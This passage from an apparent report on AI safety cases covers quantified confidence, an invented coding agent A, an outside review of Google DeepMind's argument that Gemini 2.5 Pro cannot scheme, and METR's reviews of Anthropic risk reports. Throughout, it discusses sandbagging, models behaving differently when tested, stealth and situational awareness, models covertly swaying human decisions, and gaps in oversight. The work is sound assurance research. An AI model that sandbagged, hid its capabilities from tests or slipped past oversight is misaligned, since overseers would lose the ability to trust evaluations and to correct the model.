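| 10% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 917 | 1 in 5,263 |
| 1% | 1 in 99 | 1 in 5,025 | 1 in 9,174 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 909 | 1 in 9,099 | 1 in 9,911 |

The fallback limit needs evidence that still holds if the doubt is correct. If the doubt is that A behaves differently when it recognises a trial, the trials cannot justify the limit, but a separate guard might. If A makes at most one forbidden attempt per task and the guard lets through at most 1 in 100 attempts, the limit of 1 in 100 holds however A behaves, provided that whatever makes the claim false doesn't also disable the guard.

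All the figures in the table are above the bound, so a company that wants the average itself to meet 1 in 10,000 has to prove a stricter claim. If it claims 1 in 20,000, with a doubt of 0.5 per cent and a fallback limit of 1 in 100, the average is just under 1 in 10,000. Without the fallback limit, the company would need at least 99.995 per cent confidence in that claim.

The formula also helps with a choice that Barrett and colleagues describe, between a strong claim held with less confidence and a weaker claim held with more. Suppose the strong claim is a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 with 5 per cent doubt, and the weaker claim is 1 in 1,000 with 0.5 per cent doubt. If failure is certain when a claim is false, the worst-case probabilities are about 1 in 20 and 1 in 167, so the weaker claim is better. If a fallback limits the failure probability to 1 in 100 when a claim is false, they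 are about 1 in 1,680 and 1 in 957, so the stronger claim is better.

Clean work in network N also rules out the most extreme possibilities. If A broke its limit on every task, the company would know after the first one. After 100 clean tasks, or five days at 20 a day, the most damaging violation rate A could plausibly still have is about 1 in 100. A much higher rate would probably have produced a violation already, and a much lower one would add little to the chance of a violation on the next task. If the company started with a doubt of 1 per cent, the worst-case chance of a violation on the next task is now about 1 in 7,300 instead of 1 in 99. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a general method for this, called conservative Bayesian inference, which looks for the failure rates that fit the record and give the worst prediction. The improvement depends on a log that would have shown any violations.

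Stopping early also limits the harm. If the company has a 1 per cent doubt about the claim, and A would fail at every task if the claim were false, it should expect up to about 18 violations over 1,800 tasks. If it detects each violation at once and switches A off after the second, the expected number is at most about 0.02. A rule for switching A off could therefore be worth more than a long effort to reduce the doubt from 1 per cent to 0.5, although it would not protect against a first violation that deleted something irreplaceable.

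### Whether the numbers help

The main evidence against numerical confidence is a survey by Graydon and Holloway, which Bloomfield and Rushby summarise. It examined 12 published methods. Five used Bayesian networks, which link probabilities in a diagram. Five used Dempster–Shafer theory, which keeps disbelief separate from ignorance, or something similar, and two used other techniques. Graydon and Holloway changed the original authors' examples and could make every method give implausible results.

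Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that these methods fail because they try to measure confidence and check the reasoning at the same time. Their method, Assurance 2.0, checks the reasoning first and calculates probabilities only if the argument is sound. The explanation is reasonable, but as of 2024 they had not yet tried their method on Graydon and Holloway's examples, though they said they intended to. Until somebody does, their two rules remain untested on the examples where the other 12 failed.

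They also say that the absolute values "carry little significance" and are useful mainly for comparing different arguments about one system, or different parts of one argument. Suppose a claim about A rests on five parts at 95 per cent and a sixth at 80 per cent. The product is 62 per cent. Raising the weak part to 95 per cent would bring it to 74 per cent, while raising one of the others to 99 per cent would bring it only to about 65 per cent. The team can therefore see that it should work on the weak part next, and this would still be true if all the estimates were somewhat too low.

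Comparing two differently built arguments is less reliable, because errors in the estimates may not affect both equally. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the numbers mainly for less critical systems, where a developer may want to know how much confidence it loses by gathering cheaper evidence. Barrett and colleagues found numerical estimates hard to obtain but think the effort of producing them improves the case.

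Both rules would also have given very low confidence in aircraft that turned out to be safe. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that the rules don't account for how such systems work. A flight controller recalculates its commands many times a second, so it soon corrects the effect of a small error, and backup units often mask other errors. Agent A has less of this protection, because a wrong write stays in the repository until somebody finds it. An engineer who thinks the low figure for A is too pessimistic, as it was for aircraft, would have to say what corrects A's mistakes.

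### Allowing for defeaters that nobody listed

All of these calculations start from the doubts that somebody has written down. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend adding a claim such as "something is missing here" to the argument to mark a gap. That claim has no support, so a strict calculation reduces confidence in the top claim to zero. Their software lets people choose a smaller reduction, but its size is then a guess.

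For A, the company could base the guess on the two reviewers' separate lists, which contained 16 defeaters and suggested that about 4 more were missing. If 2 of the 16 proved true and serious enough to break the bound, and the missing ones are like the known ones, the chance that at least one of the 4 would also break it is 1 − (14/16)⁴, or 41 per cent. If only 1 defeater in 100 were that serious, the chance would be about 4 per cent, which is still most of the 5 per cent that a claim with 95 per cent confidence allows for all doubts combined. More clean trials cannot reduce this chance if the trials would miss the problem.

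A developer could build a track record like the weather forecaster's by noting, for every bound claim it closes, whether a defeater found later would have changed the verdict. If 20 claims in a row survived, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate of such verdicts would be about 14 per cent. That is a modest result for 20 completed cases, and it applies to the next claim only if the work resembles the earlier work. But the track record includes defeaters that nobody thought of, because it counts what went wrong afterwards whatever the reason.

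Developers often plan to catch unexpected problems by monitoring a system after release. Barrett and colleagues point out that this is circular, because the developer has to assess the risk that monitoring will miss a new kind of attack before accepting that remaining doubt, and nobody can estimate the risk of an attack that nobody has imagined. They suggest putting more weight on resilience, the ability to limit harm and recover from it. For agent A, that could mean backups that restore any file in network N within an hour. Backups would not make the bound more likely to hold, but they would support a separate claim about damage, even when the cause of a violation is missing from the list.

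### Stating the doubts in words

A company can also report the remaining doubts without giving a level of confidence. Graydon describes an earlier proposal of this kind, which he helped to write. For each step of the argument, the developer explains in words why it deserves belief, how the team looked for gaps, and why the remaining gaps are acceptable. A critical reader can then look for a gap that the team missed or dismissed too easily.

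Bloomfield and Rushby propose that the evaluator of the case write a "sentencing statement". It declares the system adequately safe or unsafe, or the case insufficient for a judgement, and gives reasons under set headings. Under one heading, the evaluator answers what evidence could disprove the case, which is a useful question for someone about to approve A. Bloomfield and Rushby also sort the remaining doubts by risk. Significant doubts must be removed, and negligible ones may stay. Minor doubts must be monitored as a group, since ten of a kind might be acceptable but a hundred would not be.

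The table shows how a manager might read the same invented state of A's case in each form. The open defeater is that A may behave differently when it recognises a trial.

| Form | What the manager reads | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 15 of 16 defeaters eliminated | Which one is open and how much it matters |
| Probability | 93 per cent confidence | The reason for the other 7 per cent |
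| Fuzzy term | High confidence | The same, and the rule that combined the terms |
| Worst-case rate | At most 1 in 14 per task | That this assumes a violation on every task if the claim is false |
| Words | The trials do not show how A behaves when it does not recognise a test. Comparing replayed tasks with early use would help to settle this. | How likely the problem is |

Only the written version gives the manager a next step, such as ordering the comparison or running A behind a stricter guard until the results are in. It is also harder to inflate, because a reader can see when the listed defeaters are trivial. But written doubts can't be added together, so many minor ones may jointly exceed the bound without the manager noticing.

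For A, the company should first describe the open defeaters in words. It can use numbers to add up the accepted doubts that have credible likelihoods, decide which part of the argument to strengthen next, and calculate how bad the rate could be if the claim is false. A single percentage for the whole case would mostly reflect how many parts the argument has and who supplied the estimates.

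## A published inability argument under outside review

Agent A and the company that runs it are invented, so no outsider has tried to break the argument about them. Outsiders have reviewed an argument that Google DeepMind made about a real model. In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, then one of Google's leading models, in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*. They argued that the model was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming. In April 2026, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues went through the argument claim by claim in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*.

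### What Google DeepMind argued

As the reviewers describe it, the case has two branches. One branch says what a misaligned model, meaning one whose aims differ from its developer's, would need in order to cause severe harm. It would need to be as good at concealment as the most skilled people. It would also need basic situational awareness, which is knowledge of what it is, where it is running and who oversees it, together with the ability to use that knowledge. The other branch says that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. In short:

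severe harm ⇒ (stealth and awareness)

not (stealth and awareness)

therefore no severe harm.

A developer who can defend both premises never has to show that the model's aims are good, which is much harder.

Phuong and colleagues supported the need for stealth by comparing the model with employees. They reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their own company, so a model under comparable oversight would need comparable skill. They cited expert consensus to support the need for awareness.

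They then ran five tests of the model's stealth, such as whether it could conceal what it had done, and compared its results with those of people. Eleven more tests measured awareness. In most of these, the model worked as an agent on a Linux computer and could finish its task only if it noticed that it had to change a configuration file.

Phuong and colleagues also listed doubts about their own case, ten by the reviewers' count. Five concern oversight. A model might have some other superhuman skill, act faster than people can check, or get more opportunities to do harm than a person does. The company might oversee it less closely than it oversees employees, and might have commercial reasons to do so. The other five concern the tests. Both sets of tests may be too hard or too specific, the model may have underperformed on either set for reasons other than inability, and the human comparison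 rests on a few noisy results.

They nevertheless expected the case to hold for the near future, including for the model's immediate successors over four months. The reviewers inferred that Google DeepMind regarded the ten doubts as acceptable residual risks. They found no estimate of how large those risks were and no reasons for accepting them, so the doubts are still open in the terms used for agent A.

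### Four person-months of work

Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, or about 78 working days in total, not much less than the 92 it took to build the CERN case.

| Step | What the reviewers did | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Read about safety cases and Assurance 2.0 | Some members had never worked on a safety case before |
| First reading | Each read the paper alone and wrote down doubts | The team could already see that the case was incomplete |
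| Scope and logic | Checked the claim, its purpose and every step of the argument | 20 defeaters |
| System model | Drew the deployed system, including tools, memory, monitors and the people in charge | 11 components, of which Google DeepMind's tests covered one, the language model itself |
| Routes to harm | Brainstormed ways that severe harm could happen and worked out four kinds | Some of them needed neither stealth nor awareness |
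| Evidence and theory | Looked for counterexamples, read the cited literature and graded the test results | Little support for the claim about deployment |
| Counter-cases | Wrote the strongest arguments against the case | Three counter-cases |

Together, the six reviewers spotted many of the eventual findings on the first reading, and those with more experience of AI and safety engineering spotted more. The reviewers note that with closer contact they could have sent the case back early and asked for the missing information before spending more time on it. For the company that runs agent A, this suggests paying a few experienced outsiders for a first reading before committing to a full review.

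At the end, the team went back to its first notes and found several doubts it had never followed up. One was that the case treats scheming as something a model either can or cannot do, although a model might manage it only some of the time. Another was that the paper's argument is presented as an inability argument but repeatedly relies on human oversight.

### The twenty defeaters

Google DeepMind had already noted half of the 20 defeaters on the published list. The labels skip two numbers, D1.1.2-1 and D1.2.2-1, so an earlier draft may have had 22. One entry repeats another for the second set of tests, and a single entry covers sandbagging, test recognition and future improvements in scaffolding, so the number of defeaters is no better a guide here than it was for agent A.

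The reviewers do not sort the list into the three kinds of defeater, but most entries fit one of them. The table shows six.

| Defeater | Kind | Noted by Google DeepMind | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The top claim covers any severe harm, but the argument covers only scheming inside the company | Undercutting | No | Narrow the claim, or add arguments about the other ways to cause harm |
| A model with stealth but no awareness can still cause harm, because its instructions may contain the information it needs | Rebutting, against the claim that harm requires both | No | Show that the model lacks both capabilities |
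| The company may oversee models less strictly than employees for commercial reasons | Rebutting, against the claim that oversight will be as strong | Yes | Limit the claim to a setting with specified oversight, and withdraw it if the oversight is missing |
| The paper cites threat modelling as evidence that oversight works but does not include it | Undermining | No | Provide evidence of how well reviewers and monitors perform in realistic conditions |
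| The tests mostly examined the model on its own, without the tools and other software around it | Undercutting | No | Test the whole deployed agent, or limit the claim to what was tested |
| Few people took the comparison tests, and their results were noisy | Undermining | Yes | None |

The top claim in Google DeepMind's diagram is that the model, in a given deployment, "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Phuong clarified the intended claim before the review began, and the reviewers understood that its breadth was deliberate. Google DeepMind assumed that its oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If the claim relies on that oversight, it is partly about a barrier. Tests of what the model can do cannot support that part, just as tests of agent A's coding skill don't measure the permissions in network N.

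Two terms in the claim are also undefined. The reviewers had to define "severe harm" themselves, as a loss of more than $1 billion, more than 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and products that billions of people use. The claim about agent A at least specifies a network, a rate and a period.

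The remedy in the table's second row weakens the argument more than it seems to. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the model has the necessary stealth despite its test results, and an independent 10 per cent chance that it has the awareness. The original argument fails only if the model has both, which has a 1 per cent chance. An argument that needs both to be absent fails if the model has either, which has a 19 per cent chance.

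The 1 per cent figure is too optimistic, however, because both sets of tests rely on the same method. A model that underperformed on purpose in one set would probably do so in the other. If the two doubts are either both true or both false, the original argument has a 10 per cent chance of failing.

Even showing that both capabilities are absent would not be enough if some harm requires neither. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, an engineer lets a coding agent change the settings of a live system. The agent proposes a change that makes an outage more likely, a colleague approves it without seeing the problem, and the system later fails for customers who run payments or hospitals on it. This scenario involves no scheming. Google DeepMind could reply that its argument does not cover such accidents, but then the top claim has to exclude them.

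### Counterexamples to the premise about oversight

The need for top human-level stealth depends on another claim in the diagram, that people under default oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for cases in which people had caused severe harm under such oversight.

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. By one estimate, losses in the UK alone were $2 billion or more. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the stock market in 45 minutes, and it lost more than $460 million. The reviewers attribute the damage in both cases to access to a privileged system and the failure of ordinary controls, and neither incident required anyone to hide anything.

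Knight Capital's loss was less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers require for severe harm, so it does not refute the claim under their definition. CrowdStrike's loss does, because one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen.

Phuong and colleagues could answer that they meant deliberate sabotage, whereas both companies made mistakes. They would then have to reword the claim and find evidence for the new version. The diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as evidence for the current claim, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph with the comparison to employees, which they call an intuitive analogy.

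The expert consensus on awareness turned out to rest on two sources. A 2022 report by Ajeya Cotra describes how a model could learn to deceive its overseers. The reviewers accept that it supports the claim that deliberate scheming requires some awareness, but it does not establish how much. A paper by Richard Ngo and colleagues explains why awareness matters and also discusses failures that require none, such as a model that learns to exploit flaws in its reward. Google DeepMind's case uses the explanation but not the discussion of those failures.

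### Grading the test results

Two of the reviewers weighed the tests using the approach behind confirmation measures. They gave their answers in words, on a scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, because they thought any numbers would be too subjective and the tests were too dependent on one another.

| Claim | Stealth | Situational awareness |
|---|---|---|
| The tests measure the capability that matters | Moderate | Weak |
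| Gemini 2.5 Pro does badly on the tests | Moderate | Moderate |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the capability that matters | Weak | Weak |

The grades fall between the test result and the claim the safety case needs. This is the gap between "something measured" and "something useful". A model may fail the tests because they cover too little, because it is bad at something else they require, or because it was tested without the tools and memory it has in deployment.

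The reviewers gave substantial weight to only two of the five stealth tests. A third required long-term strategy, so a model could fail it through bad planning. In one appendix they judged the remaining two tests weak, and in another they judged them weak evidence *against* Google DeepMind's claim. The August 2026 paper about RobotCorp, which Barrett and Bloomfield also co-wrote, adds that the model did better than people on two of the five tests. That makes a "moderate" rating look generous for the claim that the model does worse than people.

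The awareness tests had a different weakness. Nine of the eleven tested whether the model noticed that a configuration file had to change, so the reviewers count about three distinct tests. Suppose a model with basic awareness would still fail each distinct test half the time, and a model without it would always fail. An aware model would fail all eleven tests with a probability of 1 in 2,048 if they were independent, but would fail three independent tests with a probability of 1 in 8. From even odds, failing every test would raise the probability that the model lacks awareness to 99.95 per cent with eleven independent tests and 89 per cent with three.

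Most of the awareness tests also lasted only a single session, so they could not detect awareness that builds up in a model's memory. By day 80, agent A's notes give reason to suspect this kind of awareness.

The two reviewers who did the grading say it forced them to look at the evidence from several angles, but that the results "were not directly useful". They recommend it to other reviewers only if there is time. This is a modest benefit for a technique central to Assurance 2.0, although the dispute here was mostly about what the tests measured, which no formula for combining results can settle.

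### Three counter-cases

The reviewers also built three arguments against the parts of the case that its conclusion depends on most. These work as large undercutting defeaters because each is meant to show that the case does not justify its conclusion, not that Gemini 2.5 Pro will cause severe harm. That is easier to establish than the counter-case for agent A, which gave a numerical estimate of expected violations.

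The reviewers' counter-case against the tests has six parts, any one of which they consider sufficient if it is strong enough. One is that nothing in the case rules out sandbagging. Another is that Google DeepMind relies almost entirely on tests of behaviour and never argues that such tests are sufficient, whereas engineers in other fields combine them with formal analysis, operating experience and independent assessment. The reviewers add that systems able to cause severe harm typically have to show failure probabilities of about one in a billion, which by the 3/*n* rule would take about 3 billion clean trials. Google DeepMind gives no failure probability in its case, so the reviewers imported this standard from other industries, and a reader may think it is the wrong one for an internal research model.

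Their second objection concerns human oversight. The paper does not specify who reviews the model's work, who can stop it, or how quickly. Commercial incentives favour less oversight, and people's time for review is unlikely to grow with the amount of work models produce. One of Google DeepMind's own tests also counts against relying on oversight, because models in it swayed people's decisions 35 to 56 per cent of the time without detection.

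The last counter-case concerns factors outside the model. A test covers one version at one time, so the case also needs evidence that the company controls changes to its models, protects its testing software, resists pressure to relax its controls, and employs competent people to do the safety work. The reviewers note that Phuong and colleagues themselves recommend taking the paper's human baselines "with a pinch of salt" and call their thresholds "somewhat arbitrary". The reviewers think someone in an established industry would have caught such weaknesses before anyone used the results as safety evidence.

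### Deployment standards for a possible research paper

All of this assumes that the case supported a decision to deploy the model, which the reviewers could not establish. The public model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro cites the case, but Google DeepMind's safety framework, published later, describes its approach to misalignment as exploratory. Each reviewer wrote down what the company might have wanted from the case, and the combined list has 14 purposes, including supporting a deployment decision, pre-empting criticism and inviting outside feedback.

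Some of the criticisms are much weaker if the paper was research, because few people would expect a research paper to include a hazard log or a formal rating of how critical the system is. The unsupported premise about oversight and the over-broad claim are faults either way.

The reviewers contacted Google DeepMind only to clarify the top claim at the start and to invite comments on a draft near the end. They therefore could not tell whether the company had not done a piece of work or had not published it. For future cases, they suggest that developers who must keep some evidence confidential should state that it exists, explain its role in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers. Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply to the review.

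The team set out to show that the system was not safe to deploy. That is a sensible way to offset the developer's bias, but it means the result presents only one side of the argument. The review was also an experiment with Assurance 2.0, a method Bloomfield helped to develop. He and his co-authors concluded that the method had enabled them to find important problems, but they did not compare it with a review that used another method or none. The team also noticed so much on its first reading that it is unclear how much the later steps added.

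The reviewers credit Google DeepMind with an unusually explicit argument and with releasing its tests for others to use, and they describe the gaps as typical of the field. They also worry that public criticism could discourage companies from publishing safety cases. Partly for this reason, they recommend that safety cases be signed by the organisation rather than by named employees, who may find criticism hard to take. A company could still name the person who accepts each residual doubt, since that person answers for a decision and not for the whole argument.

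### Reusing the case for a robot maker

Another test of a safety case is whether others can build on it. In August 2026, Barrett and colleagues tried to use Google DeepMind's case as a ready-made component of a safety case for their fictional company, RobotCorp.

It did not fit, because the case relies on oversight that RobotCorp would not have and concerns harm on a different scale. The reviewers define severe harm as starting at $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit of $10 million. Barrett and colleagues conclude that the supposed inability case was a control case, one that relies on barriers around the model.

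The part of the case about robot software still relies on the inability argument. It now also relies on physical limits on the robots that no software can override, and on checks that should catch harmful code before it goes into the product, such as refusing any code that nobody can trace to an approved requirement.

Their table of defeaters for the whole case has 18 entries, and none has been eliminated.

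| Part of the case | Defeaters | Rated high | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 4 | 2 | 1 superseded, 3 unresolved |
| Inability | 11 | 3 | All unresolved |
| Overall structure | 3 | 1 | All unresolved |

The superseded entry shows how a defeater can change a system. Google DeepMind's case had assumed that oversight works as well on AI systems as on people. Barrett and colleagues found no evidence for this assumption, withdrew it, and replaced it with the claim about code checks. They left the old assumption in the file, marked as withdrawn, so later readers can see why the case changed.

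The inability leg relies on a single kind of test for both stealth and awareness, which is one of the high-rated defeaters against it. Barrett and colleagues expect to delete this leg from any future version. They consider many of its defeaters fatal to an inability argument on its own but less serious in a case that relies mainly on controls.

The controls also lack support so far, since nobody has gathered evidence for the code checks and the case does not specify what share of harmful changes they must catch. Because so many defeaters remain open, Barrett and colleagues changed the decision. The fictional chief executive now decides whether to pay for developing the controls and collecting the evidence, instead of whether to deploy the coding agent. A case with many open defeaters can support that decision because the list shows which work needs funding.

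The two papers share authors, so the August paper does not independently confirm the April review. It does find that a company that buys a model would have to build its own controls and its own argument for them. Barrett and colleagues know of no published case that argues a model is safe regardless of setting because its aims are good, and they expect inability arguments to stop working for the most capable models.

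### A review with more access

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show what outsiders can do when the developer cooperates. For a review published in May (METR, 2026), Anthropic gave METR unpublished material. The review covered a section of Anthropic's February report arguing that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR found that a survey of people who used the model provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and people find it hard to give calibrated answers to such questions. It found too that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that AI could substantially speed up AI research, and so add to the danger, well before it fully automated the work. METR would probably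 have disagreed with the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It agreed because its own later tests, and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field, indicated that the model was incapable of doing so. METR therefore upheld an undercutting defeater against the argument but accepted the claim on other evidence.

METR's verdicts vary from review to review. METR (2026) wrote its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* in March with access to an unredacted text, and found that Anthropic had mostly presented its evidence clearly.

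Such access still depends on the developer. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside four participating companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, may request an outside review of each risk report, but thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for the August 2026 report.
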